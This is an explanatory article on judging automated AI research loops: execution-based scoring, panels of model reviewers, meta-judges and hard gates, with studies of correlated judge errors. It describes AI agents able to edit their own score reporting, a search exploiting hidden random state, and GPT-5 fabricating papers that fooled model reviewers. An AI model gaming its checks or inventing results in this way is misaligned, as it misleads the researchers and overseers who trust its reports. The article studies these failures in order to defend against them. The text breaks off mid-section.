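# Judging automated research by what its code does: review panels, meta-judges and hard gates

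## How an automated research loop decides what passes

An automated research system uses a large language model to carry out some or all of the work in a research project, such as proposing an idea, writing code to try it, running the experiment and reading the result. Some systems also write the paper. Many repeat this cycle many times without anyone checking each round. A *research loop* is a system that repeatedly proposes a claim or a change, tests it, scores it and uses the score to choose the next attempt. The *generator* is the model that writes the claim, thesis, code or paper.

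The scoring method determines what the loop reports as a finding. In some systems, another language model grades the write-up. In others, the grade depends on what a program printed or measured when it ran. The choice matters because a write-up can describe a result that the experiment never produced.

Automated research loops are older than language models. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) trace them to a "Robot Scientist" that ran its own cycle of hypothesis and experiment on yeast two decades ago, and to automated machine learning, where programs search for the model design with the best measured performance. In both traditions, the search usually came with a way to check its results. Ding and colleagues argue that systems built on language models search without this built-in check.

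### A loop with a single number

Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, a small public repository on GitHub, gives about the simplest working example. A coding agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model, on one graphics processor, overnight. Three files matter. The human writes program.md, which holds the agent's instructions in plain text. The agent may edit train.py, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. Nobody edits prepare.py, which holds the data preparation, the time limit and the evaluation function. One round goes like this:

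1. The agent edits train.py. It may change the architecture, the batch size, the learning schedule or anything else in the file.
2. It runs the file, which trains a model for five minutes of clock time, not counting startup and compilation.
3. It reads the measured loss on validation text, which the model did not train on.
4. If the loss went down, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it restores the previous version and tries something else.

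At five minutes each, the loop runs roughly 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a night. The loss is measured in validation bits per byte (val_bpb), the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of the validation text. It equals the total negative log-likelihood of the text, in natural-log units, divided by the product of ln 2 and the number of bytes. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits, so lower is better. Counting per byte rather than per token keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the model's vocabulary. The fixed time limit also helps keep it fair, because a large, slow model and a small, fast one get the same five minutes. Karpathy notes the drawback that the loop finds the best model for that time on that machine, so results from different machines are not comparable.

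Fortune (2026) reported that the analyst Janakiram MSV had named the pattern "the Karpathy Loop" and reduced it to one editable file, one objectively testable metric and one time limit. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the edits from Karpathy's own run cut the time that nanochat, the codebase behind the exercise, needs to reach the level of the older model GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The agent found, among other things, that one group of parameters, the value embeddings, had no regularization. The loop scored edits by the loss after five minutes of training, so the shorter time to GPT-2 level is some evidence that the edits did more than fit that score.

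*Execution output* is whatever a program prints, returns or measures when it runs, including errors. Autoresearch uses *execution-based scoring*, which means the score depends on execution output and not on any text describing the work. It scores each edit by the loss, which the agent's description of the edit doesn't affect.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the design's success to its signal, a single unambiguous number. That number can still be misleading. An edit that does nothing useful may get a slightly lower loss by chance, and the loop keeps it. This is a *false pass*, in which a judge or gate accepts unsound work. An edit that would have helped after an hour of training may look worse at five minutes, and the loop discards it. This is a *false rejection*, in which a judge or gate refuses sound work.

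*Gaming*, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is a different failure. It means getting a passing score without having the property the score should measure. Gaming is possible in autoresearch. As charleslow explains in a notebook on the code, train.py takes the time limit and the evaluation function from prepare.py, but train.py itself stops the training and prints the final number. The agent can therefore edit the lines that report its score, and only a written instruction stops it from printing a smaller number.

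A *hard gate* would close that gap. It is ordinary code that applies a fixed rule and blocks any work that fails, regardless of any judge's verdict. The autoresearch rules, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) restates them, come close because they count a run as a failed experiment if it crashes, overruns its time or yields no readable loss. But the agent applies that rule itself, and it may make an exception for an obvious bug that it can fix quickly. A full hard gate would be a script outside the agent's reach that compared prepare.py with the original, ran the evaluation separately and refused any edit that failed.

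The validation text also gives less protection than it seems to. The model in training never learns from it, but the agent gets a score on it after every run and uses that score to choose what to try next. After a hundred rounds, the agent has selected changes that suit that text. A *held-out test* is a test or dataset that the generator cannot see or change while it works. Here, that would mean scoring the model on different text after the agent has stopped.

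### When the output is a thesis or a paper

Suppose the agent then writes a paper about its edit, claiming that regularizing value embeddings improves language models in general and explaining why. The lower loss does little to support these claims. It doesn't show whether the baseline got equal tuning, whether the effect survives another random seed or a model fifty times larger, whether the explanation is right, or whether somebody had already published it. Each question needs its own evidence, and some can't be answered by any program.

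Code tends to fail visibly. A script with a syntax error stops, whereas a paragraph with a gap in its argument can read as smoothly as a sound one. But running code catches only some errors. Another survey, *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), points out that generated code can run without an error message while implementing the wrong algorithm, and that fluent writing can obscure unsupported claims in a manuscript.

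So designers add a *judge*, a model that gives a score or verdict on the generator's work. A *panel* is a group of judges, or of critics with different roles, that examine the same work. The AI Scientist, for example, uses a panel of model reviewers to read the manuscript. Some systems add a *meta-judge*, a model that reads the panel's output and gives the final score. Besides commenting, a critic can write a *counter-test*, a program meant to show that a claim is false. *We Have Compilers for Code. We Need Compilers for Reasoning*, by danielalami, describes ZTARE, a system in which a meta-judge uses the output of such programs as its evidence.

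### Why repetition makes a judge's errors worse

An automated research loop can try repeatedly to get past a judge, which raises the chance that unsound work eventually passes. If the judge passes unsound work with probability p and the generator makes n independent unsound attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Accepting 5% of unsound papers might be tolerable for a journal that sees each paper once, but with 20 such attempts the chance of at least one false pass is 64%.

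| False-pass rate p | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A hundred attempts is ordinary for an automated research loop. Autoresearch makes that many in one night, and Kong and colleagues describe a system called FARS that wrote 100 papers in 228 continuous hours. They put the cost of a paper from The AI Scientist at about $15.

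How reliable a loop's results are also depends on what share of its attempts are sound. If a loop makes 100 attempts, 10 of them sound, and its judge accepts 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the rest, it will accept on average 9 sound results and 4.5 unsound ones. A third of the results it reports will then be unsound. Better judging or better proposals would lower that share.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in a real loop they are not. Twenty near-copies of one bad paper may all fail for the same reason, in which case the true risk is lower than 64%. The risk can also be higher, because the generator learns from the score and the loop keeps and builds on any phrasing or shortcut that earns an undeserved point. Ding and colleagues worry most about a judge from the same model family as the generator. Earlier studies they review found that judges score text higher when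 they recognize it as their own, and that this effect depends on how predictable the text is to the judge. Training teaches a generator to write predictable text, so the judge's mistakes tend to favor the generator's habits, and repeated attempts find those mistakes faster than chance would.

Execution-based scores have the same problem in milder form, because measurements contain error and a loop keeps versions that scored too high by chance. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen language models rewrite their own task instructions, four rewrites at a time. The loop kept a rewrite whenever it scored better than the current version on a small selection set. By the end of a run, the loop's own score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out test items by 13 to 20 percentage points with a 16-item selection set and by 1 to 5 points with a 256-item set.

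A change that lowers true accuracy by one standard error of the measurement will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time if the noise is normally distributed. When it does, the measured effect averages 1.53 standard errors above the true one, so the harmful change enters the log as a gain of roughly half a standard error. Bad changes were common in the experiments, where only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first improved on the version they would replace. If each round uses fresh test items and all proposals are equally harmful, Hu and Tang's model implies that true performance drifts downward while the log shows a gain for every accepted change.

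In tests with small models on question classification, bank queries and school mathematics, the stricter acceptance rules that were tried did no better over whole runs than keeping every change that improved the score. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate of this kind was still off by about 6 points. Autoresearch measures loss over a large body of text, so I would not apply these figures to it, but the bias should run in the same direction.

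*Build, Don't Play* (2026), in which research agents developed a program for the computer game Hearthstone Battlegrounds, shows the same effect and a worse one. The best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds used to choose it but lost 0.7 on unseen seeds. A gate against this was then added to the loop. In another case, a search method seemed to raise the rate of first-place finishes by 23.6 points. The search ran on copies of the game that included the state of the random-number generator, so it had access to the random outcomes that would actually occur. The gain disappeared with fresh random numbers, although the execution output was genuine in both cases.

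### Why a panel needs members that err differently

Adding judges to a panel helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges must all agree before work passes, and each accepts 20% of bad work. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8% of bad work. If all three accept the same bad papers, the panel still accepts 20%, because the second and third judges catch nothing the first missed. Real panels fall somewhere between these two rates.

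Requiring unanimity also makes the panel refuse more sound work. If each of three judges wrongly refuses 10% of sound work, independently of the others, the panel refuses 27% of it.

In recent measurements, model judges' errors were far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers where the better answer was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same pair 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The majority was wrong on nearly 7% of pairs, compared with about 2% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

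The standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) converts this correlation into a number of effective votes, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judgments from five smaller open-weight models, each prompted in two ways, had ρ = 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 effective votes. The three frontier judges had ρ = 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind eventually helps very little.

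Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same when nine somewhat older models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's accuracy was 72.0% and its best member's was 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. The correct answer in these datasets is the majority view of 100 human annotators, and people often disagree about such sentences, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

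Neither study tested its judges on research papers, so the exact correlations may not transfer. Greater independence also does not always improve accuracy. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective votes of their six frontier judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five weaker models, but the three-company panel still had higher majority accuracy on those pairs, 93.3% against 91.5%. Varying the evidence is more promising, because a model that reads a manuscript and a program that reruns the experiment are unlikely to fail on the same paper. Ding and colleagues also rank executable tests and held-out measurements above mixed panels as sources of independence, though they base this on their reading of the literature and did not measure it.

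### What published systems let a reader check

The survey by Ding and colleagues does measure what the builders of such systems disclose. They searched for work from 2023 to June 2026, added a few older or related systems by hand for contrast, and screened 125 candidates down to 35. They read 26 of these in full and coded each on seven points, including level of autonomy, evaluation method, released materials and how the builders checked novelty. Twenty-four of the 26 are systems that run, and the other two are a study and a position paper.

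Twenty of the 24 systems (83%) have released code, but only nine (38%) come with random seeds (the starting values of the random-number generator) or execution traces (step-by-step logs of a run). Without these, a reader can run the code but may not be able to reproduce the result in the paper. The papers for nine systems describe a method of checking novelty, and the papers for 16 disclose how the presented results were selected. For the other eight, a reader cannot know how many attempts it took to produce a success, which is the n in the formula for repeated attempts.

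The survey counts nine of its 24 systems as closed loops, which feed their results back into the choice of the next step. Ding and colleagues call a loop externally validated only if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, decides whether a result changes the next hypothesis. Only CAMEO, a materials-research platform from 2020 that predates the current language-model agents, meets that standard, because physical measurements determine its next experiment. The builders of another system say it is a closed loop, but the released material contains no evidence of this. The remaining seven are "mechanical", driven by an internal metric, a benchmark score or an automated reviewer.

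That last category includes both loops that follow an executed benchmark and loops that follow a model's opinion of a manuscript, so we can learn little from the count about which kind deserves more trust. Autoresearch, which follows its own loss, would presumably belong there too.

One person did all the coding, so the labels need some caution. A second coder independently recoded ten systems and agreed on 90% of the labels for released materials, but on only 50% for autonomy and 60% each for novelty checks and result selection. The second coder worked from abstracts alone, which often omit such details, so the low figures do not prove the full-text coding wrong. Still, the numbers on code and seeds are more reliable than the count of nine closed loops, which depends on the autonomy label. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released repositories run.

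## The AI Scientist: a panel of model reviewers that reads the manuscript

The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university partners, carries out machine-learning projects in four phases: generating ideas, running experiments, writing the manuscript and reviewing it (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*).

### What runs and what gets a score

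The system runs real code for its experiments. In one version, a human supplies a working code template. In the other, the system writes its own starting script and tries many variants of it in four stages. It gets a basic implementation working, tunes it, carries out the main experiments, and then runs ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. The best-performing variant from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. After each experiment, a model writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal, and the system writes the manuscript from these notes and the plots.

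Up to this point, execution output steers the work. The review phase uses the text. A component called the Automated Reviewer reads the manuscript and fills in a form based on the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The form has:

- numerical scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, and for the reviewer's own confidence
- lists of strengths and weaknesses
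- a decision to accept or reject.

The Automated Reviewer produces five separate reviews. The model then uses all five to make the final decision, acting as a meta-judge, like the area chair who weighs a paper's reviews at a conference. One model appears to fill all six roles, so shared errors are probably at least as common here as Hossain and colleagues found them to be between models from different companies.

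The panel's soundness score is an opinion based on how the manuscript describes the experiments. The review never reruns the code, so a reviewer can notice a misreported result only when the text contradicts itself or looks implausible.

Yamada and colleagues also use the score to measure progress. Papers produced with newer models or more computing time score higher. With recent models, the Automated Reviewer scores the average paper close to the borderline for a workshop. Some of that rise may come from better prose. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites earlier work in which model reviewers rated model-written papers above human-written ones. It also cites a study of real reviews in which the apparent leniency of AI-assisted reviewers disappeared after adjusting for paper quality.

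### Agreement with past conference decisions

To validate the reviewer, Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, whose reviews are public. They tested it on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model may have seen in training along with their outcomes, and on a second set from 2025, after the model's training data ended.

The headline measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Tossing a coin or giving every paper the same verdict scores about 50%. Plain accuracy is less informative because conferences reject most submissions. On the older papers, always rejecting would have been right 65% of the time, as often as the Automated Reviewer was.

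| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Accepts a rejected paper | Rejects an accepted paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 73% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 65% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 63% | 52% | 17% |

The human figures come from an experiment that measured how much reviewers agreed about the same submissions. Yamada and colleagues conclude that their Automated Reviewer performs on par with humans, and its balanced accuracy supports this. But it accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas human reviewers rejected about half of the papers that other reviewers had accepted.

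Suppose the generator in a research loop writes 100 papers, of which a conference would accept 10. At the 2025 rates, the Automated Reviewer would pass about 8 of those 10 and 47 of the other 90. Human reviewers would pass about 5 and 15. Most of the passed papers would be weak in both cases, but the Automated Reviewer would pass about three times as many weak papers as human reviewers.

Conferences sometimes reject sound papers for being dull or unclear, so 52% is not strictly a rate of false passes. Their decisions are also noisy. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) cites a NeurIPS experiment which implied that only 43% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the process were repeated. Its own simulations for ICLR put that figure at 75% in 2017 and 66% in 2020. A perfect judge of soundness could therefore score well below 100% on this test, and a judge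 that shared the reviewers' taste in writing could score fairly well without checking whether any number was right.

The reviewer is meant to judge AI-written papers, but the validation papers came from human researchers, most of whom presumably ran the experiments they described. Few of those papers would describe an experiment that never took place, so the 66% is little evidence of how the reviewer would handle one that did.

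### The workshop trial

Yamada and colleagues then sought human reviews by submitting three papers by The AI Scientist, with the organizers' permission, to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on interesting negative results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the top-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, having decided beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated paper.

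The human team picked the most promising outputs at each stage, then selected the final three papers for their fit with the workshop's topic, their formatting, and whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. The Automated Reviewer cannot check the code by reading a manuscript. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have written the same three papers without this filtering, but alongside others and at a higher total cost. That is a fair point about what the system can write, but it doesn't show how often an unfiltered paper would pass.

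The workshop also had a fairly low bar, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances. The team's researchers judged that one of the papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. They list incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in running experiments and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

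### When the manuscript and the runs disagree

A system can run its experiments properly and still describe them wrongly. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to The AI Scientist with a narrower task. The system starts from one published paper and its code, looks for a limitation, and tries to improve the method. A coding agent writes the new code but isn't allowed to run it. A separate script runs the code and labels it buggy if no result file appears.

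That label works as a hard gate, but it only shows that the program produced a file. The system then has up to 50 rounds to beat the original method, and it stops at the first version that does. Hu and Tang's work on selection suggests that a gain found this way tends to look larger than it is.

DeepReviewer, an automated reviewer from another group, gave the resulting papers an average of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for three earlier systems. The template-free version of The AI Scientist, which wrote the workshop paper, scored lowest. Miyai and colleagues then checked their own system's papers for invented content. In their risk report, they warn of descriptions of work the system did not do, which are hard to detect, and list misread results, unsuitable citations and the possibility of gaming the review score. A paper with fabrications can still score well because DeepReviewer judges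 only the paper, and an invented experiment can make it look more thorough.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that Beel and colleagues examined twelve experiments by an early version of The AI Scientist and found that five failed to run properly, and that four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. It also reports a test by Luo and colleagues of how well an auditor can spot hidden faults in method. With the manuscript alone, the auditor was right 53.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, since the test set was balanced between faulty and clean cases. With the records of the work as well, it was right 81.5% of the time. Some of the faults arose naturally and others were induced for the test, so the exact figures are hard to apply to other systems.

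Published human work has a similar problem. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes an audit of 110 economics and political science articles. Twenty-six contained substantive coding errors, although 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible. At least nine of the faulty articles must therefore have had code that reproduced their results, so rerunning the code would not have exposed their errors either, and someone had to read it.

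### How many planted errors model reviewers find

Other faults are visible in the manuscript, and researchers can plant some to measure how often a reviewer finds them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) with 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They made four copies of each paper and left one unchanged to count false alarms. To each of the other three they added one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one citation error, at varying severity. A subtle numerical error might be a second decimal that differs between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. One paper had too few equations for all the mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors.

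Twelve reviewers then read the copies, and three models from different companies decided which errors each review had caught. These are some of the detection rates on the astrophysics papers, in percent:

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 |
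| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro when both were given the same one-sentence request for a referee report. A result for "AI reviewers" in general therefore doesn't mean much unless the model and prompt are reported.

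Claude Code in this test is Claude Opus 4.7 with the ability to run programs and fetch papers. It scored 12 points higher than the plain model under the same detailed prompt on numbers, 16 points higher on mathematics, and no higher on general errors. These differences are only a rough estimate of what the tools add, because the margins of error on the rates run from about 8 to 18 points. Skepthical, which the same researchers built, checks equations with computer algebra and numbers with Python, and always retrieves the cited papers. Its advantage on citations disappeared on the machine-learning papers, where GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found 81.1% of all errors and Skepthical found 76.7%, a difference small enough to be noise. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the clean copies.

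Two small open models specialized for reviewing machine-learning papers did worst. Each found fewer than 3% of the errors, even in machine-learning papers, although one had been trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. Their small size may explain much of this, but the results show that a model can learn to write conference-style reviews without learning to find mistakes. That is a reason not to treat agreement with conference decisions as a measure of error detection.

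*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers in controlled trials found only between a quarter and a third of inserted errors, and that training them helped little. The errors in these trials differ from those in the benchmark, so we can't directly rank models against human reviewers, but the better models probably catch more slips of this kind than a typical referee does.

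Omissions are harder to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71, and together they caught 93, so different systems caught different errors. The seven that they all missed were deletions of information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which pooling would normally increase. Missing information is a particular concern with research loops, whose papers may leave out failed attempts.

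Errors that occur naturally also seem harder to find than planted ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites SPOT, a 2025 test built on 91 errors in published papers that the papers' authors had confirmed. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at best about one in 16 of the errors a model reported was a confirmed one. Newer models would probably do better. The same survey describes a test in which edits that undermined a paper's soundness did not have a statistically significant larger effect on automated reviewers' scores than superficial edits did. A loop acts on the score, so an error can stop a paper only if it affects the score.

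### Reviewing the same paper again

Model reviewers also give the same paper different scores from one run to the next. A University of Auckland team had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%, but for at least 91.5% of papers the ten scores stayed within one point.

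Voss considers a reviewer that gives the same paper a 6 one week and a 7 the next to have failed at its most basic task. That seems harsh, since human reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. The variation matters mainly near the acceptance threshold, where a generator can exploit it by resubmitting a paper unchanged. A paper that passes in three readings out of ten has an 83% chance of being accepted within five tries. The AI Scientist reduces this problem by using five reviews. Averaging five independent scores cuts their random variation by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, although the area-chair model does not have to decide by averaging. Averaging also does not correct a mistake that recurs in every reading.

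The instructions can matter far more than this random drift. Torres describes an experiment by Le Guellec and Kim in which four models reviewed 200 papers that journals had published. Adding one sentence saying that the manuscript had already been revised once raised the overall acceptance rate from 4% to 18%. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rate rose from 15.5% to 68.5%. Accepting only 4% of published papers is extremely strict, whereas the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that a conference had rejected. A model reviewer's strictness depends heavily on its set-up, so whoever builds a loop has to calibrate the reviewer against papers of known quality.

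### The case for reading

Even with these error rates, a loop that writes papers needs a reviewer that reads them. No program can measure whether a result is important or an explanation is clear, and checking novelty requires comparing ideas with earlier literature. Much of science also has no code to run, but a reviewer can still read a proof, an interview study or a history of trade policy. AI review scales easily, and the AAAI-26 conference added one to each of the 22,977 papers it sent out for full review.

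*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which cites that deployment, makes the strongest claim for model reviewers. King and Worthington run a service at Harvard that pays experts to review drafts. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, they took 134 of these reviews, had Claude Opus review the same papers, and asked GPT-5.5 and three former journal editors which review was better. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time. The editors, who looked at ten pairs, preferred it in 87% of cases.

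Ten pairs is a small sample, and the editors rated the quality of the reviews. A review can be thorough and well argued even if the paper's data never existed. Earlier comparisons cited by King and Worthington also had conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while two editors at a cardiology journal, working blind, rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

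The AI Scientist's 66 to 69% doesn't show which qualities its reviewers judge well, because a single accept-or-reject decision mixes soundness, novelty and clarity. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) tested these qualities separately by having GPT-4o referee papers from two 2024 finance meetings and checking which ones the top three finance journals published over the next two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after an adjustment for the authors' reputations. Only the scores for correctness and exposition had predictive value, not those for originality and significance, and a referee guide that stressed importance did not help. The same pattern appeared with accounting papers and with GPT-5.

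This weakens the usual argument for model reviewers, which is that they can judge originality and importance while execution can't measure either. Publication in a top journal is an imperfect measure of importance, so the model's opinions may contain some information that this test missed. The evidence on novelty is more direct. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 benchmark in which 18 models compared a paper with a possible earlier source and judged whether the paper's task, problem and method were new. Their verdicts were often right, but the models much less often gave evidence and reasoning that supported them, and they did worst on methods.

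## Tests with fabricated and rewritten papers

The planted-error studies added a few mistakes to real papers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gave model reviewers papers with no research behind them. Two later experiments took real papers and changed mainly the writing. None of these three used hidden instructions to the reviewer, which most conferences forbid.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

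Jiang and colleagues adapted The AI Scientist's code and removed the part that runs experiments. GPT-5 proposed topics in AI research, made up results, turned them into figures and tables, and wrote full papers around them. A paper went to review if it compiled and had the required sections, figures and references.

The reviewers were three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and the panel's score was the average of their overall ratings. To set a pass mark, Jiang and colleagues ran the panel on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A pass mark of 7 gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's 32%. They also tried 6.67, because the conference had accepted about half of the papers that scored at least that high.

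Each fabricated paper used one of five ways of looking convincing, or all five together:

| What the paper relied on | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large gains over earlier methods | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Favorable choice of comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished, consistent presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
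| A proof with a hidden flaw | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The 82% in the paper's abstract is therefore the highest acceptance rate at the easier pass mark. Every acceptance in the table is an error, because the papers are fabricated. At the stricter pass mark, every kind of fabricated paper still passed at least as often as real submissions, and papers claiming very large gains passed twice as often.

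Every version used at least one of the five techniques, so the experiment doesn't show how a plainly written GPT-5 fabrication would have scored. No human reviewers read the papers, and newer models might do better.

The reviewers sometimes raised integrity concerns, which GPT-5 identified by reading the reviews. The reviewer o3 raised them most often, for 26 to 51% of papers, depending on the technique, but it still gave acceptance-level scores to 26 to 52% of the papers it flagged. The other two models flagged only 1 to 8% of papers, so the share of flagged papers that still got acceptance-level scores from them (up to 100%) means little.

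Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. One added an integrity check to the normal review, and the other replaced the review with the check. These are the shares of papers that each model flagged as possible fabrications:

| Reviewer and method | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review with check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
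| o3, check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini, review with check | 0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review with check | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

Guessing would be right half the time. With 100 papers, the standard error is about five points, so only o3's 67% is clearly better than chance. Adding the check to the review also raised the panel's acceptance rate at the stricter mark from 28% to 44%. Those rates appear to cover the mixed set, so some of the additional accepted papers may be real.

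Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This rule would work much like a hard gate, except that a model's opinion would trigger it. At o3's best rates, the rule would stop about eight in ten fabricated papers and hold up more than four in ten real ones.

### What averaging over reviewers can guarantee

The same paper contains a proof that larger panels make more reliable decisions. Suppose M independent reviewers score a paper on a scale from a to b, each with variance σ², and the paper's expected score is a distance γ from the pass mark. Then

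P(wrong decision) ≤ exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

The bound shrinks exponentially as M grows. With three reviewers, a 1-to-10 scale, and σ and γ both equal to one point, it is still 69%. Errors in the team's simulations were well below the bound.

In the proof, a decision is "wrong" if it differs from the one the reviewers' own expected score would give. The proof accounts for random variation around that score but not for whether the paper is true. If the models tend to treat an invented table as real, a larger panel will accept it more consistently. The proof also assumes that reviewers are independent, and measurements by Hossain and colleagues suggest that model judges are far from independent.

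The generator in this experiment received no reviews or information about the reviewers. The acceptance rates therefore apply to a first submission and don't measure what a feedback loop would add. Even without feedback, four independent papers at the lowest rate in the table, 32%, would have a 79% chance of at least one acceptance.

### Revising a paper with the reviewer's feedback

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, did measure the effect of feedback. They collected more than 500 recent unpublished preprints in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, leaving out papers with fatal flaws and those that model reviewers scored very high or very low. They then divided each paper into three zones:

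- The abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion could be rewritten, but without adding claims that the original did not support.
- Descriptions of methods and results could be rephrased or reorganized, as long as the facts stayed the same.
- Data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results could not change.

Each paper went through up to eight rounds of review and editing, structured like a research loop but without experiments. In each round, a model read three reviews of the current version, listed the recurring complaints and chose from more than 20 kinds of edit. It then edited the paper and obtained three new reviews. The new version replaced the best one so far if its reviews met fixed thresholds for more praise and no markedly harsher criticism, and if its combined score was higher. The rating had 80% of the weight in that score.

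| Reviewer | Rating before | Rating after | Average gain | Papers gaining at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

The average gain was 1.21 points on ICLR's ten-point scale, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. Choosing the best of eight rounds favors lucky scores, as in Hu and Tang's experiments. But scores from repeated reviews of one paper had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points, so luck could explain at most about a quarter of a point of the gain.

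The reviewers could be persuaded only up to a point. When a paper's weaknesses came from real gaps in its experiments, such as testing on a single dataset, its score tended to level off between 5.0 and 5.5.

On a subset of the papers, Yang and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones:

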